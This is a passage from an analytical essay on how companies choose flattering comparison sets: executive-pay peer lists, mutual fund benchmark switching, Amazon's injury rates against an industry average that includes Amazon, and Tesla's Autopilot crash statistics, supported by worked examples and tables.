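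The 2006 gap, which serves as the baseline, may also have been lower than usual, because the SEC had published a draft of the rule that January and some boards may already have been choosing peers more carefully by spring. If so, part of the later rise was a return to old habits once boards saw what others were getting away with. Faulkender and Yang acknowledge this possibility. And because the rule applied to all listed companies at once, there is no exempt group to compare them with, which makes it hard to tell what would have happened without the rule in years that included a financial crisis.

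Bizjak, Lemmon and Nguyen found that peers were closer to the company in sales in 2007 than in 2006. Faulkender and Yang confirm this over a longer period. Among firms with data for both years, the share of peers with between half and twice the company's sales rose from 50% to 54%, and the share within the same range for assets rose from 45% to 50%. The lists therefore improved on size, which a sceptical shareholder would check first. But chief executives' pay still varied among companies of acceptable size, and boards kept choosing peers whose chief executives were well paid.

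The gap didn't grow significantly at companies whose directors sat on fewer outside boards, while at companies with busy boards it rose from $1.39 million to $1.79 million. It also stayed about the same where a few institutions held large stakes and grew where ownership was more scattered. This suggests that disclosure helps when somebody has the time and the incentive to read the list of peers. Protest votes alone did not seem to be enough to keep the gap from growing. At companies where at least a fifth of votes had gone against management on pay, the gap was already $1.85 million in 2006, and it reached $2.34 million by 2009.

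Albuquerque and colleagues also found that the gap's effect on pay grew between 2006 and 2008, but they interpreted the trend differently. When they divided the gap into its two parts, they found no increase in the effect of the self-serving part using Faulkender and Yang's design, and only weak signs of an increase using Bizjak's. Their interpretation depends on that division, which has the problems already mentioned.

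Evidence from a longer period is partly more favourable to the rule. According to the abstract of *Obscured Transparency?*, which covers eleven years of lists, average bias has fallen in recent years but its effect on pay has grown. De Vaan and colleagues also found that companies have become more alike in how biased their lists are, and suggest that norms are emerging about how far a company can go. They may well be right, and such norms would also explain why the same amount of bias now has a larger effect on pay, since a list that stays within them attracts no objection.

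It is hard to credit the 2006 rule with the decline, because other pressures arrived in between. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave shareholders a non-binding vote on executives' pay, and firms that advise large investors on how to vote began to look more closely at pay practices. The votes were 97% in favour of the board's proposal in 2012 and 98% in 2013, but de Vaan and DiPrete cite research showing that many companies changed their practices beforehand to avoid a negative recommendation from these firms. The rule clearly did make all this research possible. Before 2006, researchers mostly had to guess a company's peers from its size and industry.

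### How one company's pay reaches others

A company that overpays its chief executive raises the benchmark for every company that names it as a peer, and more companies may then start to name it, as they did with The Trade Desk. Even a careful board that chooses its peers honestly and pays the median will pay more if some of those peers chose their own lists less carefully.

The figures from Faulkender and Yang's first study give a rough idea of how far this could go. If we assume, generously, that a 1% rise in peers' pay causes a 0.58% rise in a company's own, then among companies that name only one another as peers, an initial 1% rise at every company would lift the benchmarks and so raise pay again, for a total of about 2.4%, or 1 ÷ (1 − 0.58). The true figure should be lower, because real companies also name peers outside any such group and part of the 0.58 is surely correlation rather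 than cause. DiPrete, Eirich and Pittinsky, whose 2010 study Faulkender and Yang cite, estimated that leapfrogging of this kind could explain a considerable fraction of the rise in US executive pay over fifteen years.

Publishing the lists may have added to the problem by showing boards what their rivals were doing. The follow-up study found some evidence of this at companies with a new chief executive, where the board is usually in its strongest bargaining position. In 2006 the gap at these companies was less than half as large as at other companies ($594,000 against $1.33 million), but by 2009 it was larger than at the others ($1.73 million against $1.52 million). Faulkender and Yang suggest that boards felt they had to match competitors' lists to attract candidates, or wanted to signal confidence in an unproven chief executive. The gap grew most where the new chief executive came from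 outside the company, but that comparison is based on seven people in 2006 and six in 2009.

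## Mutual funds that change their benchmark index

A mutual fund pools investors' money to buy shares or bonds. US funds must show their returns over the past one, five and ten years alongside those of at least one market index in the prospectus, the document they give to prospective buyers. The SEC wanted investors to see how much the managers had added to the market's return.

A mutual fund chooses its own benchmark index, and it has many to choose from. Robertson, in *Passive in Name Only*, collected the indexes that US mutual funds use as benchmarks and found that the overwhelming majority were the main benchmark of only one fund. Even indexes that cover much the same companies can have quite different returns. Swedroe (2022), in *How funds change benchmarks to flatter their performance*, reports that from 1994 to 2021 the Russell 2000 returned 9.5% a year and the S&P SmallCap 600 returned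 11.1%, though both track small US companies. A small-company fund that returned 10% a year would have beaten the first index and trailed the second.

### Backdated comparisons

A fund may also change its index, and the new index then replaces the old one for past years as well as future ones. A fund that adopts an index this month can publish a backdated comparison of its returns with the index's over the last ten years, although nobody was measuring the fund against that index at the time. The SEC requires the fund to keep showing the old index for one year after the change, much as it does for the return graphs of listed companies, and after that the fund can drop it.

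In the invented example below, a fund uses Index A for five years and then switches to Index B. The five-year figures compound the yearly ones.

| Year | Fund (%) | Index A (%) | Index B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | −4 | −5 | −3 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Five years | 31.7 | 34.0 | 29.5 |

The fund's five-year return is 31.7%, which is 2.2 points below its old index and 2.2 points above its new one, Index B. For a year after the switch, a careful reader of the prospectus can see both comparisons. Someone who buys the fund two years later sees only Index B and has no reason to suspect that the fund used a different index before.

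### How often funds switch, and to what

In *Moving the Goalposts* (2025), Mullally and Rossi studied these changes using data they collected by hand from prospectuses. Their summary of the work, *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance* (2022), covers 2,870 funds from 2006 to 2018, of which 1,050 changed their benchmarks at least once. These 1,050 funds made 2.27 changes on average. In a typical year, about one fund in fifteen made a change, according to *SEC Loophole Lets Funds Mislead Investors on Performance* (2022), ThinkAdvisor's news report on the working paper.

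The indexes that funds added had lower past returns than the ones they already used, by 0.83 points over one year, 2.39 points over five years and 4.81 points over ten. These must be cumulative figures, because a fund would be unlikely to choose an index that had lagged by 4.81 points every year for a decade. The advantage therefore comes to roughly half a point a year over the longer periods. That is much less than in the invented example, but it is an average over all the additions, including those not meant to make the fund look better. Funds also tended to drop indexes with high past returns.

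The direction of the gaps is more certain than their exact size. Swedroe cites a July 2021 draft of the same study, in which the added indexes lagged by 2.21 points over five years and 6.12 over ten. The ten-year gap shrank by more than a point between the two versions, while the five-year gap barely changed.

Funds were more likely to change benchmarks if they had performed poorly, were losing money to withdrawals, charged high fees or sold their shares through brokers. Mullally and Rossi interpret the last two as signs that the changes are aimed at less sophisticated investors, who are less likely to notice a new index. In the 2021 draft, the funds that changed were also more likely to engage in "portfolio pumping", buying more of the shares they already hold just before a reporting date to push up the price. If that is right, some of these managers were inflating their funds' reported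 returns as well as choosing a more favourable index to compare them with.

Over the five years after a change, these funds took in $70 million more from investors than funds that did not change, or about 10% of a fund's size. A fund that charges 1% a year would earn up to $700,000 a year on that money. The funds continued to underperform their peers, however. The new index may not be the only reason for the extra money, because a fund that changes its benchmark may well be changing its manager or marketing too. But other research on how investors respond to benchmarks, some of it described below, makes a direct effect quite plausible.

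### Good reasons for a change

Robby Greengold, a strategist at the fund-rating company Morningstar, gave ThinkAdvisor two ordinary reasons for a fund to change its index. The manager may have changed how the fund invests, so the old index no longer fits, or may want to pay a lower licence fee to the index's publisher. Greengold said his team seldom saw such changes. Vanguard, one of the largest fund companies, said it judges an index by standards that include its construction, market coverage and cost.

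Mullally and Rossi could not ask 1,050 funds why they changed indexes, so they checked whether the changes were consistent with good reasons. A fund that changes its strategy should move to an index that fits the new strategy. The indexes that funds added had returned 5.56 percentage points less over five years than the index that best matched what the fund actually did. If we treat the best-matching index as the neutral comparison set, because it is chosen for its fit, the comparator bias is −5.56 percentage points. In the 2021 draft, 59% of the 766 added indexes belonged to a different investment style from the best match.

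They also separated the choice of style from the choice of index within a style. A fund that has moved from fast-growing companies to cheap ones has a reason to choose an index of cheap companies, even if those have done badly lately, but no obvious reason to choose the one with the lowest past return. Yet the added indexes also had low past returns compared with other indexes of the same style. Licence fees could explain this pattern only if the indexes with lower fees also happened to be the ones that had lagged.

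The added indexes had lower returns during the years covered by the funds' comparisons than in the years before or after, which suggests that funds chose them after seeing their past returns. A fund that had become more cautious might properly adopt an index that returns less year after year, perhaps because it holds safer companies, but that index's returns should then stay low after the change.

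The tests are good evidence against fee-saving and changes of strategy as general explanations, but they can't show why any particular fund switched. The practice also seems to be legal, as Mullally and Rossi note.

### Keeping an index that doesn't fit

A fund can also get a flattering comparison by naming an unsuitable index at the start and keeping it. Sensoy (2009), in *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry*, found that almost a third of actively managed, diversified US share funds named an index that did not match the size of the companies they held or their balance between value shares (cheap relative to profits or assets) and growth shares (expensive because investors expect profits to rise). Investors still put more money into funds that had beaten the named index, even after Sensoy controlled for more suitable measures of performance.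 Sensoy considers the evidence consistent with funds choosing these indexes deliberately to attract money.

Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley studied 1,745 funds from 1991 to 2015, in work that Swedroe summarises. For each fund, they looked for the index whose contents overlapped most with the fund's holdings. They counted a fund as mismatched only if this index was very different from the one in its prospectus. On average, the mismatched funds beat the index in their prospectus by 0.17 points a year but trailed the better-matched one by 1.26 points, so the change of sign in the invented example also occurs in real averages. When a fund's choice of index overstated its performance by one point, the fund attracted as much new money as it would have from a real improvement of 0.54 points.

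The mismatched funds held riskier shares than their named index did, and known kinds of risk explained about 89% of the difference in returns between the two indexes. This matters for the charge of manipulation, because extra risk makes a fund look better only when it raises returns. In a bad enough year, the same mismatch would make the fund look worse than it deserved.

*Benchmark-adjusted performance of US equity mutual funds* (Mateus, Mateus and Todorovic, 2019) examined 1,281 actively managed share funds that named the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, as their benchmark, which is the most common choice. When the funds were sorted by Morningstar's categories, only 460 (36%) belonged to the category that the S&P 500 fits. The others included funds that invested in small companies, in a single industry or around the world.

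For each category, they chose the suitable index that its funds named most often, such as the Russell 2000 for small companies. They then calculated each fund's alpha, the part of its return left after allowing for common kinds of risk, and adjusted it for the index's own alpha. Alphas were higher with the S&P 500 in 61.2% of cases, and by 0.23 points on average. But the S&P 500 was the more favourable choice in only 15 of the 22 overlapping three-year periods they tested, so a fund that kept it throughout would have looked worse in the other seven than with the suitable index.

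When Mateus and colleagues replaced the S&P 500 with the better-matched index, about 30% of the funds in the top quarter dropped out of it. They take this as support for Sensoy's view that successful-looking funds may choose their benchmarks strategically. The support is weaker than it seems, because funds at the top of any imperfect ranking got there partly by luck, and some will fall when ranked by another measure. For the same reason, some funds at the bottom should rise, and nearly 30% of the worst funds did.

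Bond funds show a similar pattern. *Credit Where It's Not Due* finds that active bond funds beat their chosen indexes by 3% over three years, and that the choice of index accounts for all of that margin. It also finds that bond funds rarely change their index, but that the changes appear strategic when they do.

### Corrections that also flatter

*Self-Declared benchmarks and fund manager intent* (Chen, Evans and Sun, 2025) provides the main evidence on the other side. Funds with mismatched indexes held 45% of the assets in the sample in 2008 and 27% in 2020, mostly because specialised funds changed to an index matching their style. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to market forces, including competition between funds, investors who learned to check the index, and pressure from large institutions. For funds with a broad strategy, they found no link between a mismatched index and flattering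 performance figures.

According to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect, the share of funds with a mismatched index fell by much less, from 34.2% to 27.2%. Large funds must therefore have accounted for most of the change. That fits the idea that institutions contributed to it, since they tend to invest in large funds, but it also means that many small funds kept a mismatched index.

Funds may appear both to move towards better indexes and to add suspiciously weak ones partly because the two studies count different things. Chen and colleagues found 662 changes among 3,706 funds, while Mullally and Rossi's averages imply nearly 2,400 among 2,870. Their data include averages of rival funds as well as market indexes, and perhaps also more of the secondary indexes that a fund can add and drop without much notice.

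The same change can both correct a poor match and flatter the fund. Suppose a fund buys value shares but has always named the S&P 500 as its benchmark. While value shares do well, the fund beats the index and nobody complains. After value shares lag for five years, the fund trails badly, and someone at the company correctly points out that the S&P 500 was never the right comparison. The fund adopts a value index with a lower past return. The new index matches the fund better, the effect Chen and colleagues found, and also makes its past performance look better, the effect Mullally and Rossi found. If value shares then recover, the change will also look like manipulation in the timing test.

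It would help to know how often funds correct a mismatch even though the better-matching index makes them look worse, which an outsider could count by keeping a log of changes. If funds make corrections only after bad years for their style, the reason they give may be true without explaining the timing. Mullally and Rossi's comparison with best-matching indexes suggests that such corrections account for only some of the changes, because the typical added index matched its fund much less closely than the best-matching index did.

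### The SEC's broader index

The SEC's *Tailored Shareholder Reports for Mutual Funds and Exchange-Traded Funds* (2022) changed which indexes qualify for the required comparison. The rule's main purpose is to make the reports that funds send to investors shorter and clearer. An appropriate index is now "an index that represents the overall applicable domestic or international equity or debt markets", as quoted in Vedder Price's *SEC Staff Issues FAQs on Tailored Shareholder Reports*. The definition applies to prospectuses as well as annual reports, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *SEC Adopts Amendments to Streamline Shareholder Reports and Update Advertising Rules* (2022).

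A technology fund can therefore no longer meet the requirement with an index of technology companies. This leaves funds much less choice in the required comparison, because indexes of a whole national market hold mostly the same large companies and have similar returns. But it also makes every specialised fund compare itself with a market much broader than the one it invests in. *What the Tailored Shareholder Report Rules Get Right*, from the Investment Company Institute (ICI), the trade association of US funds, argues that the whole market is often an irrelevant comparison for a fund that buys only energy shares, and that the new index makes the more useful one less prominent. ICI's members have a financial interest, since they have to pay for the extra index licences, but the argument about relevance is sound. In a year when oil prices jump, an energy fund can beat the market by ten percentage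 points even if its managers added nothing.

Funds may still show a narrower index alongside the broad one. In an ICI survey in summer 2025, more than 90% of the fund companies that responded had added a broad index to comply with the rule, at over 2,000 funds in total, and had kept their previous indexes. Funds still choose the narrower index themselves, so they can continue to switch it in the way Mullally and Rossi describe.

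The new definition also specifies which indexes qualify, but not whether a fund may show an index's past returns for years in which it used a different one. Mullally and Rossi's 2025 paper still describes funds as free to change their indexes, and therefore the historical returns they compare themselves with. In August 2022, shortly before the SEC adopted the rule, the two researchers had warned that simpler reports could harm unsophisticated investors by making the comparison more prominent without making it more reliable.

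### The Global Investment Performance Standards

The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) are stricter than the legal rules, but they bind only the investment firms that claim to comply with them. CFA Institute (2019), an association of investment professionals, publishes the standards. A firm must group client accounts with the same strategy into a "composite" and report the composite's return for each year next to that of a suitable benchmark, if one exists.

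Provision 4.C.32 of the GIPS standards requires a firm that changes the benchmark to disclose the date and describe the change. If the new benchmark applies only from that date, the disclosure must stay for as long as the report includes returns from the old one. If the firm also replaces the benchmark for past years, the disclosure must stay for at least a year, and longer if readers need it to interpret the record. CFA Institute's *Guidance Statement on Benchmarks for Firms* (2021) says firms should in most cases change the benchmark for the future only, and encourages those that replace past years to keep showing the old benchmark as well. It also says that changes intended mainly to lower the benchmark's return "violate the spirit of the GIPS standards".

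The standards are stricter about the firm's own side of the comparison. A firm may never apply a new definition of a composite to past years, because it could then drop the accounts that did badly. But it may replace the benchmark for past years if it finds a better comparison or if the old index has become too expensive. Greengold gave the same two reasons, and a firm with a flattering new index could easily offer either. The guidance also doesn't require firms to disclose changes in the weights of a blended benchmark, such as one that is 60% shares and 40% bonds. And a firm doesn't have to give a GIPS report to people considering a fund sold to the general public, so ordinary mutual fund investors may never see these disclosures.

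Mullally and Rossi propose that regulators allow a fund to compare each past year's return only with the index it named at the time. Suppose that in year 6 of the invented example both the fund and Index B return 6%. Over years 2 to 6, the fund is 1.0 point ahead in the backdated comparison, which uses Index B throughout, but 1.0 point behind if Index A is used for years 2 to 5 and Index B for year 6. The proposal would remove the reward for switching to an index because of its past returns. However, a fund that had honestly corrected a mismatch would have to keep the unsuitable index in its ten-year figures for most of a decade, unless it could also show the better one.

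## Amazon's warehouse injury rates and the industry average

Amazon employs well over a third of US warehouse workers, so its own injuries affect the industry average, whereas a fund that uses the S&P 500 as its benchmark can't lower the index by performing badly. When more of Amazon's workers get hurt, the average rises too, and the gap between Amazon's injury rate and the average looks smaller than it would if Amazon were compared only with other companies' warehouses.

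### Where the rates come from

The dispute is about the same recordable injury rate that the chemical makers used. A case is recordable if it causes death, loss of consciousness, days off, restricted duties or a transfer to another job, or if it needs more than first aid. The formula is:

rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 people work at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis by a coalition of labour unions, counted 39,062 cases at Amazon's US warehouse and delivery sites in 2024. The hours worked there were equivalent to 649,293 full-time jobs, which gives a rate of 6.0 cases per 100 full-time jobs.

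Two federal agencies publish the data. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, publishes the yearly injury totals that warehouses report, listed by site and employer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys a sample of employers and estimates average rates for each industry and for sites of different sizes. Anyone can use OSHA's records to calculate a rate for all warehouses except Amazon's, but the Bureau's official average includes Amazon. OSHA does not check employers' counts. *Amazon's Outsized Role* (2024), by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, quotes OSHA's warning against calling a workplace the most or least dangerous based on these rates alone.

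### The dispute of December 2024

The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) followed an 18-month investigation by the majority staff under the committee's chairman, Senator Bernie Sanders. It put Amazon's warehouse injury rate for 2023 at 6.54 and reported that Amazon's warehouses had 31% more injuries than the industry average. It also found that Amazon's rate was nearly double that of all other warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023.

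The committee accused Amazon of choosing comparisons that hid the gap between its injury rate and the industry average. Amazon compared the rate for all its warehouses with the average for warehouses with 1,000 or more employees, although only 168 of its 419 warehouses were that large. Those 168 also employed nearly 80% of all workers in that size class. Amazon also measured its progress from 2019, which the committee called an outlier year.

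Amazon replied that the report was selective and wrong on the facts. It wrote that the buildings in its warehouse comparison had 1,400 employees on average, so employers of that size were the right peers and any other category "would be misleading". In the courier and express delivery industry, where it reports the rest of its network, its 2023 injury rate was 6.3, against an industry average of 9.7. From 2019 to 2023 its US rate had fallen by 28%, and the rate of injuries that made a worker miss at least one day of work had fallen by 75%. Amazon cited faster deliveries over the same period as evidence against the committee's claim that speed was injuring people. It also noted that a judge in Washington state had thrown out the state's citations over the pace of work after hearing six weeks of evidence.

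Amazon did not respond to the point about its own weight in the average. Nor did it give a reason for starting in 2019.

The committee also suspected that Amazon's first-aid clinics kept some injuries off the log, which Amazon denied. If the committee is right, Amazon's true injury rate is higher than any figure used here.

### An average that contains the company

Let A be the company's rate, N the rate in the rest of the industry, and w the company's share of all the hours worked. The self-inclusive average is then:

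B = wA + (1 − w)N

The ratios A/B and A/N are enough to work out w. Dividing the equation by A gives B/A = w + (1 − w)(N/A). The committee's two headline findings were roughly A/B = 1.3 and A/N = 2, so 0.77 = w + 0.5(1 − w), and w is about 0.54.

The formula also limits how far a company's injury rate can exceed the average. A/B equals the company's share of the industry's injuries divided by w, its share of the hours. Its share of injuries can't exceed 100%, so A/B can't exceed 1/w, which is about 1.9 when w is 0.54. Even if other companies' warehouses had had no injuries all year, Amazon's rate would have been less than twice the average.

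But Amazon's real share is well below 54%. NELP put it at 37% of US warehouse employment in 2023, and the Strategic Organizing Center at 39% in 2024. The discrepancy comes from the rounded inputs. Other warehouses had a rate of 3.7 in 2023, so "nearly twice" was really 1.77 times. The official average was 4.8, which Amazon's 6.54 exceeds by 36%. (The committee's 31% cites OSHA's records, and it doesn't explain the difference.) Correcting either input alone brings w down to 0.47. With both corrected,

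w = (4.8 − 3.7) ÷ (6.54 − 3.7) ≈ 0.39

which agrees with the employment data. The ceiling then rises to about 2.6 times the average.

The agreement is closer than such a rough method would lead us to expect. Because the Bureau's average and the rate for other warehouses are given to only one decimal place, w could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.42. The employment figures count people, while w is a share of hours. A and N come from OSHA's site records, but B comes from a survey with sampling error. The calculation can show that a company makes up a large part of its own average, which is often all an outsider needs to know, but it gives only a rough estimate of the company's share.

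### Large warehouses as the comparison set

The ceiling is much lower in the size class that Amazon chose. NELP found that Amazon had 79% of the employment and 86% of the injuries at US warehouses with at least 1,000 workers in 2023. With 79% of the employment, Amazon's large sites could never have a rate more than 1.27 times the class average, even if they had every injury in the class. By OSHA's records, their rate was 1.09 times the average (86 ÷ 79). But their rate of 6.3 was 66% higher than the 3.8 at other companies' large warehouses.

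Amazon's argument about size is still better than the committee allowed. Only 40% of its warehouses have 1,000 or more employees, but the average can still be 1,400 because some are very large. NELP's figures imply that the large sites employed 78% of Amazon's warehouse workers, and that the other 250 sites had about 470 workers each. Injury rates are based on hours worked, so the share of workers at large sites matters more than the share of buildings. Large warehouses are therefore the natural comparison for about four fifths of the workforce.

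Warehouse size makes little difference to injury rates when Amazon is excluded. Other companies' large warehouses had 3.8 injuries per 100 workers, and their warehouses of all sizes had 3.7. Walmart's rate was slightly lower in its large warehouses (2.1) than in all its warehouses (2.3), and at TJX, which owns the TJ Maxx and Marshalls shops, the two rates were the same. The official average is higher for large warehouses (5.4) than for all warehouses (4.8) mainly because Amazon accounts for a much larger share of the large ones. A comparison by size therefore adjusts for very little except Amazon's own presence in the average. If other companies' large warehouses are used as the neutral comparison set, the comparator bias is 5.4 − 3.8, or 1.6 injuries per 100 workers in Amazon's favour.

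That neutral set also has weaknesses. It contains only 85 sites, and Walmart and TJX run 37 of them, so Walmart's low rate pulls down the set's overall rate. Some of the gap could also exist because sending pallets to shops may be easier work than packing single orders for customers. But Amazon told the committee that Walmart had a similar business, and Walmart compares its own rate with the average for warehouses of all sizes.

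Amazon's choice of year had a larger effect than its choice of size class. In March 2024 Amazon wrote that its 2023 rate of 6.5 was better than "the latest BLS average of 6.8 for employers our size". (BLS size classes go by the size of each site, not of the employer.) The 6.8 was the average for 2022, as no 2023 average existed yet. Amazon could have compared it with its own 2022 rate of 6.9, which was slightly worse. As late as July, Amazon described itself as "in line with the warehousing industry average".

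The Bureau published the 2023 average of 5.4 for large warehouses that November. Some of the fall from 6.8 may not be real, because the Bureau revised its industry classification that year. In its December reply, Amazon defended comparing itself with large warehouses but gave no warehouse rate. It compared only its courier rate with an industry average.

The table shows how much the result for 2023 depends on these choices.

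| Amazon sites (rate) | Comparison set (rate) | Amazon's rate is |
|---|---|---|
| All warehouses (6.54) | Large warehouses in 2022, Amazon included (6.8) | 4% lower |
| All warehouses (6.54) | Large warehouses in 2023, Amazon included (5.4) | 21% higher |
| All warehouses (6.54) | All warehouses, Amazon included (4.8) | 36% higher |
| Large warehouses (6.3) | Other companies' large warehouses (3.8) | 66% higher |
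| All warehouses (6.54) | Other companies' warehouses (3.7) | 77% higher |

The most useful row depends on the reader. Someone choosing between a job at Amazon and one at another warehouse needs one of the last two rows. The average that includes Amazon describes how dangerous warehouse work is nationally, which a regulator might want to know, but it is a poor benchmark for Amazon because the company makes up so much of it.

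### Couriers and the choice of industry code

Amazon's best result is its injury rate of 6.3, against an average of 9.7 for couriers. As with the chemical makers, leaving the company's own sites out of the average would increase its lead.

There are doubts about which sites belong in the warehouse industry. Employers report each site under an industry code. According to the Strategic Organizing Center, Amazon moved 393 sites from the warehouse code to the courier code when it filed its 2021 data, with no discernible change in the work done there. The code can determine whether a site looks better or worse than average. A site with an injury rate of 6.3 is 31% above the warehouse average but 35% below the courier average.

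There is a case for using the courier code, since sorting parcels for the last stage of delivery is part of a courier's business. However, Amazon leaves the deliveries to contractors, whose injuries don't appear in its figures. The industry average includes companies such as UPS, whose own employees drive the vans and carry the parcels. The two rates therefore cover different mixes of work, and one would expect a courier that employs few drivers to have a lower rate even if its buildings were no safer than other companies'.

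Amazon also changed the size class in its courier comparison. On *Our Safety Performance*, a page with data up to 2023, it wrote that it compares itself with courier sites of 250 to 999 employees "due to the nature and size of our operations". In the December reply it used the average for couriers "regardless of number of employees", while insisting on a size class for warehouses. Amazon may only have wanted a simpler figure, but it should explain why it considers size essential for warehouses and ignores it for couriers.

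The courier figure is not enough to settle a dispute about warehouse injury rates. In OSHA's 2023 records, nearly three quarters of the workers at Amazon's warehouse and delivery sites came under the warehouse code.

Industry codes cause problems for the critics as well. An Amazon representative told The Nation (2024) that reporting categories are "subjective" and that competitors report their injuries under different codes. If competitors report some of their most dangerous warehouses under other codes, the 3.7 is too low. NELP acknowledges that some companies report warehouse jobs under other codes, but nobody in the dispute has shown how many, or whether those sites have more injuries than the rest.

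### The starting year

By the Senate HELP Committee's figures, Amazon's warehouse rate in 2019 was 24% higher than in 2017 and 16% higher than in 2018. The change up to 2023 looks very different depending on where it starts:

| Starting year | Rate in that year | Change to 2023 (6.54) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 7.3 | −10% |
| 2018 | about 7.8 | −16% |
| 2019 | 9.01 | −27% |
| 2020 | 6.59 | −1% |
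| 2021 | 7.64 | −14% |
| 2022 | 6.97 | −6% |

Amazon's injury rate fell whichever starting year is used, so its claim of progress is true, but the fall is by far the largest when measured from 2019. The average of 2017 to 2019 would be a fairer base because a single bad year can't dominate it. Measured from that average, the rate fell about 18%.

The Strategic Organizing Center, a critic of Amazon, measures from 2020 and finds that the injury rate for warehouse and delivery sites together fell only from 6.6 to 6.0 by 2024. The 2020 rate was unusually low. The committee reports that injuries dropped when Amazon eased the pressure on workers to make room for its Covid precautions. Each side starts from the year that suits it best, but both choices are defensible. Amazon announced a plan in 2021 to halve its injury rate by 2025, so 2020 is the obvious baseline for judging that promise. Amazon's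 own base year, 2019, was the last before the pandemic, and the company has kept it in later reports rather than picking a new one each year.

Amazon has also added a comparison group to its stated safety goal. In 2021 Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, promised shareholders that Amazon would become "Earth's Safest Place to Work". In its safety report for 2023, the goal was to be the safest workplace "within the industries in which we operate". The committee rightly calls this moving the goalposts, although the original goal would have compared warehouses with safer kinds of workplace, such as banks.

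### Lost time and light duty

Amazon's largest improvement is in its lost-time rate, which counts only injuries that keep someone off work for at least a day. It excludes light-duty cases, in which the injured person keeps working with restricted tasks or in another job. By the Strategic Organizing Center's counts, Amazon's lost-time rate fell from 2.6 in 2020 to 1.2 in 2024, while its light-duty rate rose from 3.3 to 4.5. The combined rate fell from 5.9 to 5.7.

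NELP cites earlier research suggesting that Amazon may be giving light duties to injured workers who would once have stayed at home, to save on workers' compensation. If so, the injuries are much the same and only their classification has changed. Robots could also explain some of the shift from time off to light duties, because they take over heavy lifting. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) describes a study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran that compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its conventional ones, partly using records from 2016 to 2019. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more of the less severe kind, such as strains from repeated movements.

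Amazon's warehouses had a lower rate of lost-time injuries in 2024 than other warehouses, at 1.0 against at least 1.3 when Amazon is excluded from the average. Their rate of injuries leading to light duty was higher, at 4.9 against no more than 1.6. The union coalition adds the two rates together, which makes Amazon's rate higher overall, at 5.9 against 3.0. The combined rate is better for comparing companies because an employer can't lower it by assigning injured workers to light duty instead of giving them time off. But it counts a month at home the same as a few days of easier tasks, so it hides any real decline in severity.

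### The figures for 2024 and 2025

In 2024 Amazon's warehouse injury rate fell to 6.2, according to the Strategic Organizing Center, while the rate at other warehouses stayed at 3.7. The Center's member unions want to organise Amazon's workers, so it has a reason to prefer the harshest comparison, but it uses the records Amazon files with OSHA. Amazon's rate was also 29% above the official industry average for 2024, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives as 4.8. Amazon's safety report of March 2025 again used the large-warehouse average for the year before, 5.4, but by then Amazon's own rate was higher than that too.

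Amazon published its 2025 results in March 2026. Its US warehouse injury rate had fallen by 16% in a year and 39% since 2019, and its courier rate had fallen by 19% and 59% over the same periods. The lost-time rate in warehouses did not change from 2024. A 16% fall from the 2024 warehouse rate of 6.2 gives about 5.2, which is a large improvement for one year. The 2025 rate is well below the rate in every year in the table above, so it no longer looks good only in comparison with 2019.

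Amazon again compared its new rates with the previous year's industry averages, because the Bureau had not yet published those for 2025. The delay distorts the comparison because Amazon accounts for 39% of the industry's employment. A one-point fall in its rate lowers the industry average by about 0.4 points, so the 2024 average is already out of date for judging Amazon's 2025 rate. Amazon's estimated rate is only 8% higher than the 2024 industry average of 4.8, but about 40% higher than the 2024 rate of 3.7 at other companies' warehouses.

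If the rates for both kinds of site fell as Amazon reported, its combined US rate in 2025 was around 5, above the 3.3 it had promised to reach by then.

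## Crash rates of automated cars against human drivers

Carmakers that compare automated cars with human drivers may count different kinds of crashes for each, whereas Amazon and its critics agreed on what counts as an injury. The miles they compare may also have been driven in very different conditions.

For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 702,000 miles in the United States as a whole. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed to traffic, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* (Nedelea, 2025) reports that Tesla presented the first figure as nine times the second, after claiming ten times earlier in the year. The company's statement, quoted in full in Electrek's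 *Tesla’s Autopilot safety data is getting worse*, also gives one crash for every 993,000 miles for Teslas driven without Autopilot, and the Autopilot figure is 6.4 times that.

Autopilot is only one difference between Tesla's Autopilot miles and the US average. Drivers use it mostly on highways, in newer cars whose owners are older than the average driver, and a person supervises the system the whole time. Tesla also counts a narrower range of crashes than the US average includes.

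### Highway miles and city miles

Cars crash less often per mile on highways because highways have no crossings or cycle lanes and few pedestrians. Tesla recommends Autopilot only for highways, while the US average crash rate covers all roads.

An invented example shows how much the mix of roads can affect a comparison of crash rates. Human drivers crash 0.6 times per million miles on highways and 2.0 times on other roads. An automated system has the same two rates but does most of its driving on highways.

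| | Highway rate | Rate on other roads | Highway share of miles | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 0.6 | 2.0 | 30% | 1.58 |
| Automated system | 0.6 | 2.0 | 90% | 0.74 |

The overall human crash rate is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 2.0 = 1.58, and the system's is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.74. The system looks 2.1 times safer because it does more of its driving on roads with the lower crash rate, although it has the same crash rate as human drivers on each type of road.

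Standardising the two rates means applying the system's rate for each kind of road to the human mix of miles. The result is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 2.0, or 1.58, the same as the human rate. A real advantage would still show after standardising. If the system crashed only 1.0 times per million miles off the highway, its standardised rate would be 0.88, and the human rate would be 1.8 times as high.

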